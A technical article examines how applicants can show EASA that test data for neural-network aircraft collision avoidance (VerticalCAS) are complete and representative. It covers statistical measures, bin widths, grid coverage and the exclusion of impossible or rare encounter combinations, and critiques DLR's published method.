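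An applicant could address the conflict between completeness and representativeness by dividing the test data in two, with one part in operational proportions to estimate the error rate and another aimed at rare combinations of conditions to look for failures. Under DM-06, the applicant must already divide the data into training, validation and test sets, but this doesn't remove the conflict because EASA wants each set to be complete and representative. The concept paper gives some support for dividing the test data further. In it, EASA asks for a performance measurement on the test set and, separately, for test cases at the edges of the ODD and in adverse conditions, which are unlikely to follow operational proportions. However, DM-08 refers to a single test set with both properties, so an applicant would be wise to agree the split with EASA beforehand.

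Engineers can also keep one test set and correct the result with weights. They measure the error rate e<sub>c</sub> in each bin combination c, multiply it by the share p<sub>c</sub> of operation that falls in that combination, and add up the products:

error rate in service = p<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>e<sub>2</sub> + … 

In the example, this gives 0.11% again, even though the data are far from representative. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and EASA lists it among the ways to collect data. The method requires knowing the shares, which are hardest to establish for the rare combinations.

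Extra tests are easy to produce for VerticalCAS because the score table gives the reference advisory for any encounter on its grid. For a network that reads camera images, testing a single rare combination of conditions may require a flight in the right weather. EASA prefers real test data but lets applicants test surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model, entirely on data from that model. A network that compresses a score table seems to fit this exception.

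### Early attempts to measure the two properties

EASA and Collins Aerospace took a statistical approach in a joint 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, they studied a component that predicts remaining useful life, meaning how long equipment will last before it needs replacing. The ODD prescribed a bell-shaped distribution for the time spent in each flight regime. The team compared the recorded times with these distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test, and also tried three alternatives.

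Data pass or fail such a test at a chosen significance level, which is the risk the testers accept of rejecting data that do follow the target. The ForMuLA team found that a test could reject data that looked like a good match. Choosing another significance level could change the result, but the team would then have to justify the choice. Small data sets and bins with few expected points also made the results less reliable. The study covered only one kind of measurement, a duration, so it left open how to assess an ODD with many parameters.

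In the MLEAP Consortium's broader survey, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), researchers from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis drew on over 80 references to identify more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid other aircraft.

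The methods gave useful results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. No method isolated even a few of the influencing factors, because most had been designed for other purposes. The consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that all of them need rigorous expert analysis.

The concept paper describes several of the methods that MLEAP studied, none of which is sufficient alone. Principal component analysis projects the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot, where an empty patch may indicate missing cases. If the data has more dimensions than the plot, points in front of and behind a gap can hide it. EASA also expects the points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning out dense clusters. This helps completeness but would make the data less representative if real encounters are clustered too. Sample-wise similarity analysis compares two data sets,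 such as the training and test sets, so it does not reveal conditions missing from both.

### Three formulas for comparing data with a target

In August 2026, DLR researchers published a more detailed attempt at measuring representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. For each parameter, the engineers choose a target distribution from operational data if they have any, and otherwise, in order of preference, from reference simulations, a physical argument, or expert knowledge and standards. They record the source, divide the parameter's range into bins, and compare the number of data points in each bin with the target.

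The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = sum over all bins of (Q<sub>i</sub> − n p<sub>i</sub>)² / (n p<sub>i</sub>)

where n is the number of points, Q<sub>i</sub> the number in bin i, and p<sub>i</sub> the share that the target assigns to that bin. If the differences are due to chance alone, χ² should be close to the number of bins minus one. A much larger value leads the testers to reject the data.

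This test stops being useful for large data sets. It checks whether the data could have come from exactly the target distribution, and with enough data even a trivial difference rules that out. Suppose the target is uniform over ten bins, and five bins each hold 10.1% of the points while the other five each hold 9.9%. With 1,000 points, χ² is 0.1, far below the rejection limit of about 17. With 1.97 million points in the same proportions, χ² is 197, and the test rejects the data. The DLR team saw this in VerticalCAS, where τ closely matched its uniform target but failed the test at every number of bins they tried.

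The data probably made the problem worse. Each simulated encounter produces a sequence of states, each nearly the same as the one before. The chi-squared test assumes independent points, but these 1.97 million rows contain far less information than the same number of independent points would.

The researchers therefore replaced the test with two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's V removes the effect of the sample size:

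V = √(χ² / n)

In the ten-bin example, V is 0.01 for both data sets. The other measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

D = sum over all bins of P × log(P / Q)

where P is now the target share of a bin and Q the share in the data. A bin that has fewer points than the target adds to the sum, and one that has more subtracts from it. The total is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

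EASA sets no limits for either measure, so the researchers proposed their own:

| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

### The trial on simulated collision encounters

The team applied the method to 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of the vertical and horizontal systems, VCAS and HCAS, which had not been designed to cover an ODD. Each encounter began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the ownship started its avoidance manoeuvre at about 30 seconds. For the vertical system, the team used an ODD with relative altitudes up to 2,800 feet either way, ownship vertical rates up to 3,200 feet per minute, and τ from 0 to 40 seconds. They held the intruder in level flight and left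 out the previous advisory. The targets came from expert judgement.

| VCAS parameter | Target | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal (bell-shaped) | 89.65% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
| Ownship vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |
| τ | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |

The altitude data cover almost every part of the range, but most lie within 500 feet of zero. The target distribution is spread over the whole range, so the data are close to complete but clearly unrepresentative. For the horizontal system, the distance to the intruder, the intruder's speed and τ were excellent on both D and V. The bearing failed on D and was moderate on V, and the relative heading failed on both.

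The "good" rating for altitude looks like a calculation error. If the target put 40% of encounters within 500 feet of zero and the data put 90% there, V would be at least 1.0 by the formula above. The researchers describe V as also corrected for the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one). If they divided by 99 as well as by n, the published value of 0.17 corresponds to 0.17 × √99, or about 1.7, under their formula, which is a clear fail and agrees with D. Dividing by the degrees of freedom also makes the rating more lenient as the bins become finer. With ten bins instead of 100, the same mismatch would score roughly 0.56 and fail.

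(The figure for bins filled is odd too. With 100 bins it should be a whole number of per cent, so the team must have counted over some other division of the range.)

Empty bins are a separate problem for D because they make the formula divide by zero. The researchers assign each empty bin a share of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and rescale the rest. The size of this floor can change the rating. Suppose the data match the target except for two empty bins, each of which should contain 1% of the points. With natural logarithms and a floor of 10⁻⁶, D is 0.16, which is rated moderate. A floor of 10⁻³ would give 0.03, which is excellent, and a floor of 10⁻⁹ would give 0.30, which is poor. The floor can also make an empty bin look better than a nearly empty one, because a bin with one point in a set of 1.97 million has a share of only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

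The researchers attribute their two measures' disagreement on altitude to empty bins, but their breakdown of D doesn't support this. The largest contributions to D come from altitudes between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet on either side of zero, where most bins contain data, but not much. The explanation is more plausible for the vertical rate, where over a third of the bins are empty.

The team's final criterion requires every bin to contain at least one point before anyone evaluates D or V, so the floor should never matter. Altitude, vertical rate, bearing and heading all fail this requirement. The other four parameters pass.

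The order of the overall process is harder to defend. The researchers check representativeness first and completeness second, and repeat until the data pass both. Adding data to correct the proportions never empties a bin combination, so it would not invalidate an earlier completeness check, contrary to the researchers' argument for this order. However, adding points to fill empty combinations can upset proportions already approved. To include one point from a combination that occurs once in a million encounters and keep it in proportion, engineers need about a million points.

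### Thresholds, targets and combinations of parameters

The researchers describe their thresholds as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. They adapted the bands for V from conventions that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for the behavioural sciences, which have no connection with aircraft safety. The bands for D and V also don't match. If the target is uniform over ten bins, and the data put 13% of the points in each of five bins and 7% in each of the others, D is 0.047, which is rated excellent, and V is 0.30, which is rated poor. The researchers want to replace the bands with limits that depend on how much each parameter matters to safety, and say the method cannot support a formal certification argument until that happens.

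A rating also depends on the target distribution. The researchers concede that altitude and vertical rate failed partly because they chose broad normal distributions as targets, whereas realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes. A fail means the data and the target differ, so engineers still have to find out which one is wrong. Flight surveillance records would provide a better target.

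The excellent result for τ is also weak evidence that the test data are representative. The team chose a uniform target because τ counts down during an encounter, so recording at fixed intervals spreads its values evenly. This target is reasonable, since the real system would also run at fixed intervals. But because the team recorded the simulated data this way, they would match the target even if the encounters were unrealistic.

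The most serious gap is that the method checks each parameter separately. The collision-course data described earlier would pass, with full bins and a score of zero on both measures. The team leaves combinations to the completeness step, which would find the 90 empty ones. But suppose the engineers run 10,000 tests, with 991 in each of the ten collision-course combinations and one in each of the other 90. Every bin of each parameter would still contain exactly 1,000 tests, and every combination at least one. The data would pass both steps, although 99% of the tests are in a tenth of the combinations.

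Comparing the data with the target across combinations of parameters takes far more data than comparing each parameter separately. A common rule for the chi-squared test is to have at least five expected points in every bin, and any reliable comparison needs some such minimum. With 100 bins per parameter and a uniform target, a pair of parameters needs 50,000 points. The three VCAS parameters together need five million, more than twice as many as the DLR team had. With ten bins per parameter, 5,000 points would be enough for all three, but each altitude bin would then be 560 feet wide, more than five times the vertical separation that defines a near mid-air collision.

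## Dividing each parameter into bins

The relative altitude of two aircraft can take any value between −1,500 and 1,500 feet, so any set of tests leaves untested values in between. Computers can store only a limited number of these values, but the common 32-bit format can still represent about 2.3 billion of them. Combined with similar counts for the ownship's vertical rate and the time to closest approach (τ), this gives about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible inputs to one VerticalCAS network. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 190 billion years.

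Testers cannot test every value in a parameter's range, so they have to divide the range into parts and show that they tested each one.

### Bins, bin combinations and the grid

Testers divide each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. Bins must not overlap, so each one normally includes its lower edge but not its upper edge. If altitude bins are 30 feet wide, an intruder exactly 30 feet above the ownship falls in the 30-to-60-foot bin.

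Taking one bin from each parameter gives a bin combination, one of the boxes whose data points EASA suggests counting. The grid is the set of all bin combinations. If B<sub>1</sub> is the set of bins for the first parameter, B<sub>2</sub> the set for the second, and so on, the grid is their Cartesian product, which contains every possible way of picking one bin from each set:

B = B<sub>1</sub> × B<sub>2</sub> × … × B<sub>n</sub>

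The size of the grid is the product of the number of bins for each parameter. A bin combination is covered if at least one executed test point lies inside it, and coverage is the share of combinations that are covered.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, the DLR researchers divided the VerticalCAS parameters as follows:

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bin width |
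|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| τ | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | – |

The five parameters have 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, 233 in total, so the grid has 55,296,000 bin combinations.

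### How quickly the grid grows

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of bin combinations by its own number of bins, so ten parameters with ten bins each give ten billion combinations. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of combinations by 8 with three parameters and by 1,024 with ten.

Whether a grid is too large depends on how long each test takes. If each test is an encounter that takes one second to simulate, 55,296,000 tests take 640 days on one computer, and ten billion take over 300 years. Running a small network once is much quicker. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) ran a horizontal collision avoidance network on 860,672 inputs in 0.87 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, the 55 million combinations would take less than a minute and the ten billion less than three hours.

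Even at that speed, the computer would need about 320 years to test every combination if each of the 16 attributes in DLR's ODD for VCAS were divided into ten bins. Operational systems also have wider ranges than the research versions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the grid for a single network at about 130 million points for ACAS Xa, the system for airliners, compared with 4 million for VerticalCAS.

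### The assumption behind every bin

A test shows what the component does at one point, so engineers who count the whole bin combination as tested are assuming that the component would do equally well at every other point in it. Testers of conventional software make the same assumption when they group inputs into equivalence classes, but they can usually find the boundaries between classes in the requirements or the code. If a program sounds a horn below 1,000 feet, they put a bin edge at 1,000 feet. In a neural network, the boundaries between advisories result from training and aren't written down, so engineers don't know in advance where to put the bin edges.

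The assumption can fail because the network's advisory changes inside the bin, or because the correct advisory changes and the network's does not. Suppose an intruder in level flight appears only five seconds before closest approach, while the ownship is climbing at 300 feet per minute. The pilot reacts at once, accelerating at about a third of gravity, and either climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. The vertical separation at closest approach is then:

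| Intruder's height above the ownship | If the ownship climbs | If the ownship descends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ft | 103 ft | 86 ft |
| 12 ft | 94 ft | 95 ft |
| 20 ft | 86 ft | 103 ft |
| 25 ft | 81 ft | 108 ft |

All four encounters lie in the same bin combination. To keep the 100 feet of separation that avoids a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the pilot has to climb at 3 feet and descend at 20 and 25 feet, and neither maneuver works at 12 feet. If the network advises "descend" throughout the bin, a test at 25 feet passes and covers the bin combination, but the same advisory leads to an NMAC at 3 feet. More tests may not reveal such an error. If the network switches from "climb" to "descend" at 24 feet, tests at 3 and 25 feet both pass, but its advisory at 20 feet is wrong.

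The one-second bin for τ causes the same problem. With just under six seconds left, either manoeuvre gives more than 100 feet of separation at any altitude in the bin. A misplaced boundary does little harm much earlier in an encounter. With 20 seconds left and the intruder 100 feet above, for example, climbing gives about 380 feet of separation and descending about 560. A bin width that is too coarse at five seconds can be adequate at 20, which is one reason to make bins finer where safety matters more.

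Katz and colleagues found boundaries between advisories crossing cells throughout the VerticalCAS networks. They divided the inputs into cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory a network could issue in each one. If a cell had more than one possible advisory, they split it and checked again until only one remained or the cell reached a minimum size. The smallest cells clustered along the boundaries. Some were about 8 feet by 47 feet per minute, roughly a quarter of the DLR widths in each dimension.

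A grid almost always has some mixed cells, because boundaries rarely run exactly along the edges of cells. Narrower bins reduce the share of cells that are mixed. With three parameters, a boundary is a surface, so halving every bin width gives eight times as many cells but only about four times as many mixed ones, which cuts the mixed share by about half.

Jia and Rinard make part of the assumption true by design. They round every input to the nearest point on a fixed list before it reaches the network, so all encounters that round to the same point get the same advisory. One test per point is then enough to show what the network will do. Rounding has the same effect as looking up the nearest entry in the score table, which had worked acceptably in earlier simulations. The VerticalCAS version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also rounds its inputs, and its guarantee of correct advisories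 applies only to the listed points.

Encounters that are rounded to the same value can still differ. If the system rounded every altitude from 0 to 30 feet to 15 feet, it would issue the same advisory at 3 feet and at 25 feet, and that advisory would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Justifying a bin width

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* makes the number of bins for each parameter depend on the "granularity required", so the applicant has to justify the bin width.

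One argument for a bin width is based on physical size. The DLR researchers made their altitude bins slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320, about 39 feet. This is a sensible scale for deciding whether two aircraft would touch, but it is unrelated to where a network changes its advisory. The vertical-rate bins are also much coarser than the altitude bins for most of the encounter, because a difference of 200 feet per minute adds up to 30 feet of altitude after nine seconds and 200 feet after a minute. The researchers' later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, divides a wider altitude range into the same number of bins, making each one 56 feet wide, well over the height of an A320.

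For a network trained to reproduce a table, it is also natural to base the bins on the table's spacing. The VerticalCAS table has an entry every 25 feet close to the ownship's altitude, every 50 feet from there to 700 feet, and only every 1,000 feet at the far end of the range. Uniform 30-foot bins fit this spacing poorly, because the bin from 0 to 30 feet contains two entries and 58 of the 100 bins contain none. In the empty bins, testers have to compare the network with the nearest entry outside the bin.

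Sensor accuracy sets a lower limit on useful bin widths. If the measured altitude can be wrong by 25 feet, 5-foot bins add little, because the true altitude could lie in any of several bins. But sensor error is not evidence that the component behaves the same way throughout a wider bin. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled sensor error for HorizontalCAS, the horizontal counterpart of VerticalCAS, by widening each cell by 5% of the distance to the intruder. Many cells then allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", and they could no longer prove the system safe.

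Engineers can also choose a bin width by running the network at many pairs of neighbouring points and counting how often the two advisories differ. They pick a width at which this is acceptably rare. For a network as small as VerticalCAS, this takes very little computing. But the method needs a trained network, and the applicant has to plan the data before training. Engineers would also have to repeat the measurement after any retraining, because the boundaries between advisories may have moved.

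Another option is to keep narrowing the bins until the results stop changing, as engineers often do with simulations. Katz and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC for encounters that begin 40 seconds out with an intruder descending at 5,400 feet per minute. They assumed the worst outcome within each cell, so smaller cells gave a tighter limit:

| Number of cells | Upper limit on the probability of an NMAC |
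|---|---|
| 340,000 | 1.0 |
| 690,000 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 0.031 |
| 12 million | 0.027 |

At first, doubling the number of cells left the limit at 1.0, which was more than 30 times too high and obviously useless. But in a test campaign, an error rate that stays the same after one refinement could easily be mistaken for a settled result, so engineers should refine more than once. Katz and colleagues split cells only where it mattered, so their finest division had about 5% of the 236 million cells that a uniform one would have needed.

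A bound on how fast the output can vary gives a firmer justification. Let m be the best advisory's lead in score over the runner-up at the test point, and let K be the most that its lead over any other advisory can change per foot of altitude. The advisory then cannot change within

m / K

feet of the test point. If K is 0.02 per foot and m is 0.5, the advisory is the same for 25 feet in each direction, so a test at the centre of a 30-foot bin settles the advisory for the whole altitude range of that bin. With m = 0.1, the distance is only 5 feet. Vertical rate and τ need bounds too. Engineers can calculate K from the network's weights, but simple methods tend to overestimate it, which makes the guaranteed distance shorter than it needs to be. Close to a boundary, m approaches zero and the bound cannot justify any width. It also applies only to the network's advisory, and the correct advisory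 may still change within the bin.

### Coarser bins raise the coverage figure

The choice of width matters for the coverage figure as well, because wider bins are easier to fill. Suppose engineers hold the intruder in level flight and use one previous advisory, which leaves three parameters. They run 50,000 tests at random points, spread evenly over the ranges. The expected coverage is:

| Bin widths (altitude, vertical rate, τ) | Bin combinations | Coverage |
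|---|---|---|
| 30 ft, 200 ft/min, 1 s | 192,000 | 23% |
| 60 ft, 400 ft/min, 2 s | 24,000 | 88% |
| 120 ft, 800 ft/min, 4 s | 3,000 | 100% |

All three rows use the same tests. In the last row, a single altitude bin is wider than the separation that defines an NMAC. Doubling the bin widths can never lower the coverage figure, because a merged box counts as covered if any of the boxes merged into it was covered.

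*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* includes a rule that the number of bins must come from a sensitivity analysis and that engineers may not adjust it to reach 100% coverage. But the researchers carried out that analysis only for τ, and it examined how the data were distributed, not whether the network behaved similarly within a bin.

They also made an exception for the intruder's speed in the horizontal system, using 20 bins instead of 100. They reasoned that the range is narrow, from 845 to 868 feet per second, and that finer bins would contain too few points for the chi-squared test, which needs about five expected points in each. This is hard to reconcile with a data set of 1.97 million rows. Even if only one row in a hundred fell within the range, 100 bins would hold nearly 200 points each on average. A better reason for the coarser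 bins is that speeds within one of them differ by at most 1.15 feet per second, or about 63 feet over a 55-second encounter, which is small compared with the 500 feet of horizontal separation in the definition of an NMAC.

A coverage figure is much more credible if the applicant fixes the bin widths before counting, gives a reason for each, and reports them with the figure.

### Parameters without a numerical scale

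Some parameters are categories, such as aircraft type or kind of precipitation. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* leaves these out of its method unless engineers can put them on a continuous or ordered scale. It gives the example of time of day, which engineers can translate into ranges of illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface.

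Illuminance runs from a small fraction of a lux on a dark night to about 100,000 lux in full sun. Ten equal bins of 10,000 lux would put night, dusk and many overcast days together in the first one, so bin widths should grow in proportion to the light level. Illuminance also leaves out information that may matter to a camera. A low sun shining into the lens and a cloudy sky can give the same illuminance, but only the sun causes glare.

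Each category can be its own bin, and the Cartesian product works as before. EASA and Collins Aerospace did something similar in their ForMuLA report, where they crossed mission patterns with operating environments and inspected the resulting distribution by eye. But categories have no width, so engineers cannot refine them step by step or calculate how far apart two of them are.

The previous advisory in VerticalCAS is also a category, although the DLR researchers counted its nine values in the full grid. Engineers shouldn't merge neighbouring advisories into wider bins, even though they can be ordered from the strongest descent to the strongest climb, because VerticalCAS uses a different network for each previous advisory.

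A category can also be too broad. "Fog" includes everything from a thin haze to visibility of a few metres, and a single test in haze would count as covering the whole category. If the category is based on a measurable quantity such as visibility, engineers can divide that quantity into bins instead. There may be no such quantity for aircraft type, so engineers have to judge whether, for example, all helicopters belong together.

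## Excluding combinations that cannot occur

The VerticalCAS grid has over 55 million bin combinations, so an applicant who can justify leaving some out avoids much testing. Each exclusion needs a rule, called a constraint, and a reason. The reason can be that the combination is impossible or that it is improbable.

An argument from impossibility uses physics or the known limits of the aircraft to show that a combination cannot occur. It suits infeasible corner cases, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet during take-off. EASA expects applicants to define these cases, which are outside the ODD from the start. The experts who review the ODD can check such an argument step by step.

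Excluding a combination because it is unlikely requires data on how often it occurs and a decision about how rare is rare enough. That decision cannot be made from the data alone, because excluding a combination that might occur means accepting a risk. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* therefore permits exclusions based on likelihood only if the certification authority accepts them.

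### The altitude limit for VerticalCAS

Every combination of altitude, vertical rate and time to closest approach (τ) in the VerticalCAS grid is physically possible. Two aircraft can be 1,400 feet apart vertically with five seconds left, or 10 feet apart with a minute left. The DLR researchers instead used physics to determine from which of these states the aircraft could still have a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

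They assumed that the intruder flies level, so only the ownship changes the vertical separation. Its vertical rate is at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and in τ seconds it can close at most 53.3 × τ feet. If the intruder is h feet above or below, the smallest separation the ownship can reach by closest approach is h − 53.3τ. An NMAC requires this to be 100 feet or less, which gives h ≤ 100 + 53.3τ. The altitude range in the ODD ends at 1,500 feet, so the largest relevant altitude is

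h<sub>max</sub>(τ) = the smaller of 1,500 and 100 + 53.3τ

With ten seconds left, for example, the limit is 633 feet. It reaches 1,500 feet when τ is 1,400 / 53.3, or about 26 seconds, and the constraint excludes nothing at larger values of τ. On a plot of altitude against time, the constraint removes two triangles, one above the ownship and one below, each 26 seconds long and 1,400 feet high. Together they cover about 20% of the plot.

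The limit is a sloping line, so it cuts through some of the grid's boxes. For example, one box runs from 660 to 690 feet and from 10 to 11 seconds. Its centre is just above the limit, but an intruder at 665 feet with 10.9 seconds left is below it. To avoid excluding such states, engineers have to keep every box that the line crosses. That leaves 4,844 of the 6,000 altitude-time boxes, or 81%.

States outside the limit can no longer become a collision, but they can still occur in flight. Controllers routinely let airliners pass each other with 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so an intruder is often 1,000 feet above with five seconds left, when the limit is 367 feet. This constraint and a second one, which removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, together excluded more than two-thirds of the bin combinations that the DLR team's own simulations had filled.

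States like these remain part of the ODD. A monitor that shut VerticalCAS down whenever an aircraft passed 1,000 feet overhead would make the system useless, and EASA asks in objective DM-08 for test data that cover the whole ODD. An assessor could therefore accept the physical argument and still ask for tests in the excluded region.

Another reason to test this region is that a network can give a wrong advisory there even though no NMAC could follow. If an aircraft passes 1,000 feet overhead, for example, the correct advisory is "clear of conflict", not an instruction to descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 survey, describes the frequency of alerts in harmless encounters as the main measure of operational suitability, because needless alerts can tire pilots and erode their trust. The DLR researchers allow less critical combinations to be "tested more sparsely" instead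 of excluded, and sparser testing fits this region better.

### Assumptions behind the limit

The DLR researchers write that the constraint discards no state capable of producing a conflict. That holds only under their assumptions, and the level intruder is the most important one. Their ODD table gives the intruder the same range of vertical rates as the ownship. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, they can close 106.7 feet per second, as the researchers themselves note in general terms. The limit then rises twice as fast:

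| τ | Limit with a level intruder | Limit with both aircraft manoeuvring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 ft | 100 ft |
| 5 s | 367 ft | 633 ft |
| 10 s | 633 ft | 1,167 ft |
| 15 s | 900 ft | 1,500 ft |
| 20 s | 1,167 ft | 1,500 ft |
| 30 s | 1,500 ft | 1,500 ft |

The second limit reaches the full range at about 13 seconds and keeps about 90% of the plane, so it excludes only half as much as the first. Using the first limit where the second applies would be dangerous. For example, the first limit excludes a state in which the intruder is 1,000 feet above with ten seconds left, descending at 3,200 feet per minute while the ownship climbs at the same rate. The two aircraft would close 1,067 feet and be 67 feet apart at closest approach.

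Both limits also rest on the assumption that the danger ends when τ reaches zero. This is nearly true when aircraft meet head-on and pass within a second or so. But τ is the time until horizontal separation is lost, and Julian and Kochenderfer point out that an intruder flying in the same direction at the same speed may stay close indefinitely. An ownship overtaking at 50 feet per second (about 30 knots) takes up to 20 seconds to cross the 1,000-foot-wide zone in which an NMAC is possible. If the intruder is level and 500 feet above when τ is five seconds, an ownship climbing at full rate comes within 100 feet of it 2.5 seconds after τ reaches zero, but the limit also excluded that state. Adding the 20 seconds to τ in the formula corrects the error, but the constraint then removes only about 1% of the plane.

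Other assumptions concern measurement and manoeuvres:

- **Accurate τ.** Each second by which the system underestimates τ puts the limit 53 feet too low.
- **No sensor error.** A 25-foot error in relative altitude can put a state on the wrong side of the limit. Engineers can allow for both kinds of error by widening the limit.
- **No turns or changes of speed.** An intruder 500 feet above with five seconds left is outside the limit. If one of the aircraft turns or slows so that they meet after eight seconds instead, the ownship has time to come within 73 feet.
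- **Vertical rates that stay in range.** The 3,200 feet per minute comes from the ODD table, not from what aircraft can do. Julian and Kochenderfer's score table extends to 6,000.

In the formula, the ownship reaches its maximum rate instantly, a simplification that errs on the safe side. An aircraft in level flight that accelerates at a third of gravity needs five seconds to reach that rate, and in that time it closes only about 133 feet, half of what the formula allows.

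Julian and Kochenderfer also calculated every state that the aircraft could reach if the pilot followed the networks' advisories, and found that the vertical separation at τ = 0 would always be at least 390 feet. The states closest to a collision are therefore unreachable, as long as the networks work and the pilot responds as expected. Excluding them from testing on this ground would be circular, because the tests are supposed to show that the networks work. The result is also sensitive to the pilot's response. When the researchers let the acceleration differ from its expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. When they allowed a difference of up to 6, it fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

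### Excluding combinations because they are rare

To argue that a combination is improbable, engineers need to know how often its values occur together. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives this only if the values are independent. Two values that each occur in one flight out of 1,000 would occur together in one flight out of a million if they are unrelated, but could do so in as many as one out of 1,000 if the same circumstances cause both.

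A copula describes how parameters vary together, separately from how each one is distributed. Engineers first replace each value with its rank. A tailwind with a rank of 0.9, for example, is stronger than in 90% of flights. The probability that all parameters are at or below given values x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>d</sub> is then

F(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>d</sub>) = C(F<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>), …, F<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>d</sub>))

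where F<sub>1</sub> to F<sub>d</sub> convert values to ranks and C is the copula. A copula for many parameters is hard to estimate directly, so a vine copula builds it from copulas for two parameters at a time. It needs d(d − 1)/2 of them, or 66 for twelve parameters. Each can have its own shape, so the model can include parameters that are related only at their extremes. A single correlation figure would miss this. *An Application of D-vine Regression for the Identification of Risky Flights* (2022) found lopsided relationships of this kind among the 41 riskiest flights in its data.

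Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation*, combined vine copulas with a method for estimating very small probabilities. They studied runway overruns, using a physical model that calculates how much runway is left when an aircraft stops from twelve inputs, such as headwind, landing mass and the delay before braking. Ordinary random simulation would need about a million landings to produce a single case of a one-in-a-million event. Subset simulation instead works in rounds. The team simulated 10,000 landings, kept the 10% that stopped closest to the end of the runway, and generated 10,000 new landings at least as bad as those. They repeated this until enough landings overran. The probability of an overrun is then 0.1 × 0.1 × …, with one factor for each selection, times the share of overruns in the last round.

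For a wet runway, the team needed eight rounds when they treated the inputs as independent and seven with the vine copula. Fewer rounds indicate a higher estimated accident probability. The estimates for a dry runway, around one in a million, also rose with the copula, though they varied more from run to run. The true probability is unknown, so the trial cannot show which estimate is better. The team thinks the higher one is more realistic, because a flight that is unusual in one respect is often unusual in another. If so, an applicant who assumed independence would underestimate the probability of the combinations that lead to accidents, and might exclude them as too rare. In 2024 Höhndorf and other colleagues applied the two techniques to ODDs, removing unlikely combinations so that the simulations concentrate on realistic ones.

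For collision avoidance, engineers already have statistical models of how aircraft meet. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre, published the first models of the current generation in 2008 and 2009, according to the references in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that researchers find encounters in radar records (nine months of tracks over much of the continental US) and fit Bayesian networks to them, which represent which variables depend on which others and how strongly. One network generates the starting state of an encounter and a second generates each later step. "Correlated" models cover aircraft in contact with air traffic control and generate both flight paths together, because a controller's instructions affect both. "Uncorrelated" models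 cover aircraft flying visually and generate each path separately. For new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too few records, in which case modellers rely on expert judgement.

These models assign a probability to each of the 6,000 altitude-time boxes, but the applicant must still test every box unless the authority accepts a probability cut-off below which boxes need not be tested.

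A probability cut-off for individual bin combinations is easy to misuse. With altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and τ, the VerticalCAS grid has 192,000 combinations. If the cut-off is one in a million and 100,000 combinations lie just below it, the applicant excludes nearly 10% of all encounters. Halving the bin widths divides each combination's probability by about eight, so finer bins push more combinations below the cut-off even though operation has not changed. A limit on the total excluded probability avoids both problems. If the excluded combinations make up a share q of operation, they add at most q to the component's failure rate, even if it fails in all of them.

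Showing that q is small enough takes a lot of data. If engineers examine N independent encounters and none falls in the excluded region, they can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/N. To show that q is below one in ten million, they need about 30 million recorded encounters. Fitting a model can give a smaller upper limit from less data, but only if engineers assume that the fitted relationships also hold where there are no records.

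Rarity is also a poor guide to whether a combination matters for safety. Controllers keep aircraft apart, so two aircraft are very rarely at nearly the same altitude and a few seconds from meeting. A filter based on ordinary traffic would remove such states first, although collision-avoidance systems are installed to handle them. It would also remove many of EASA's corner cases, which by definition combine rare values and which applicants are supposed to identify and test.

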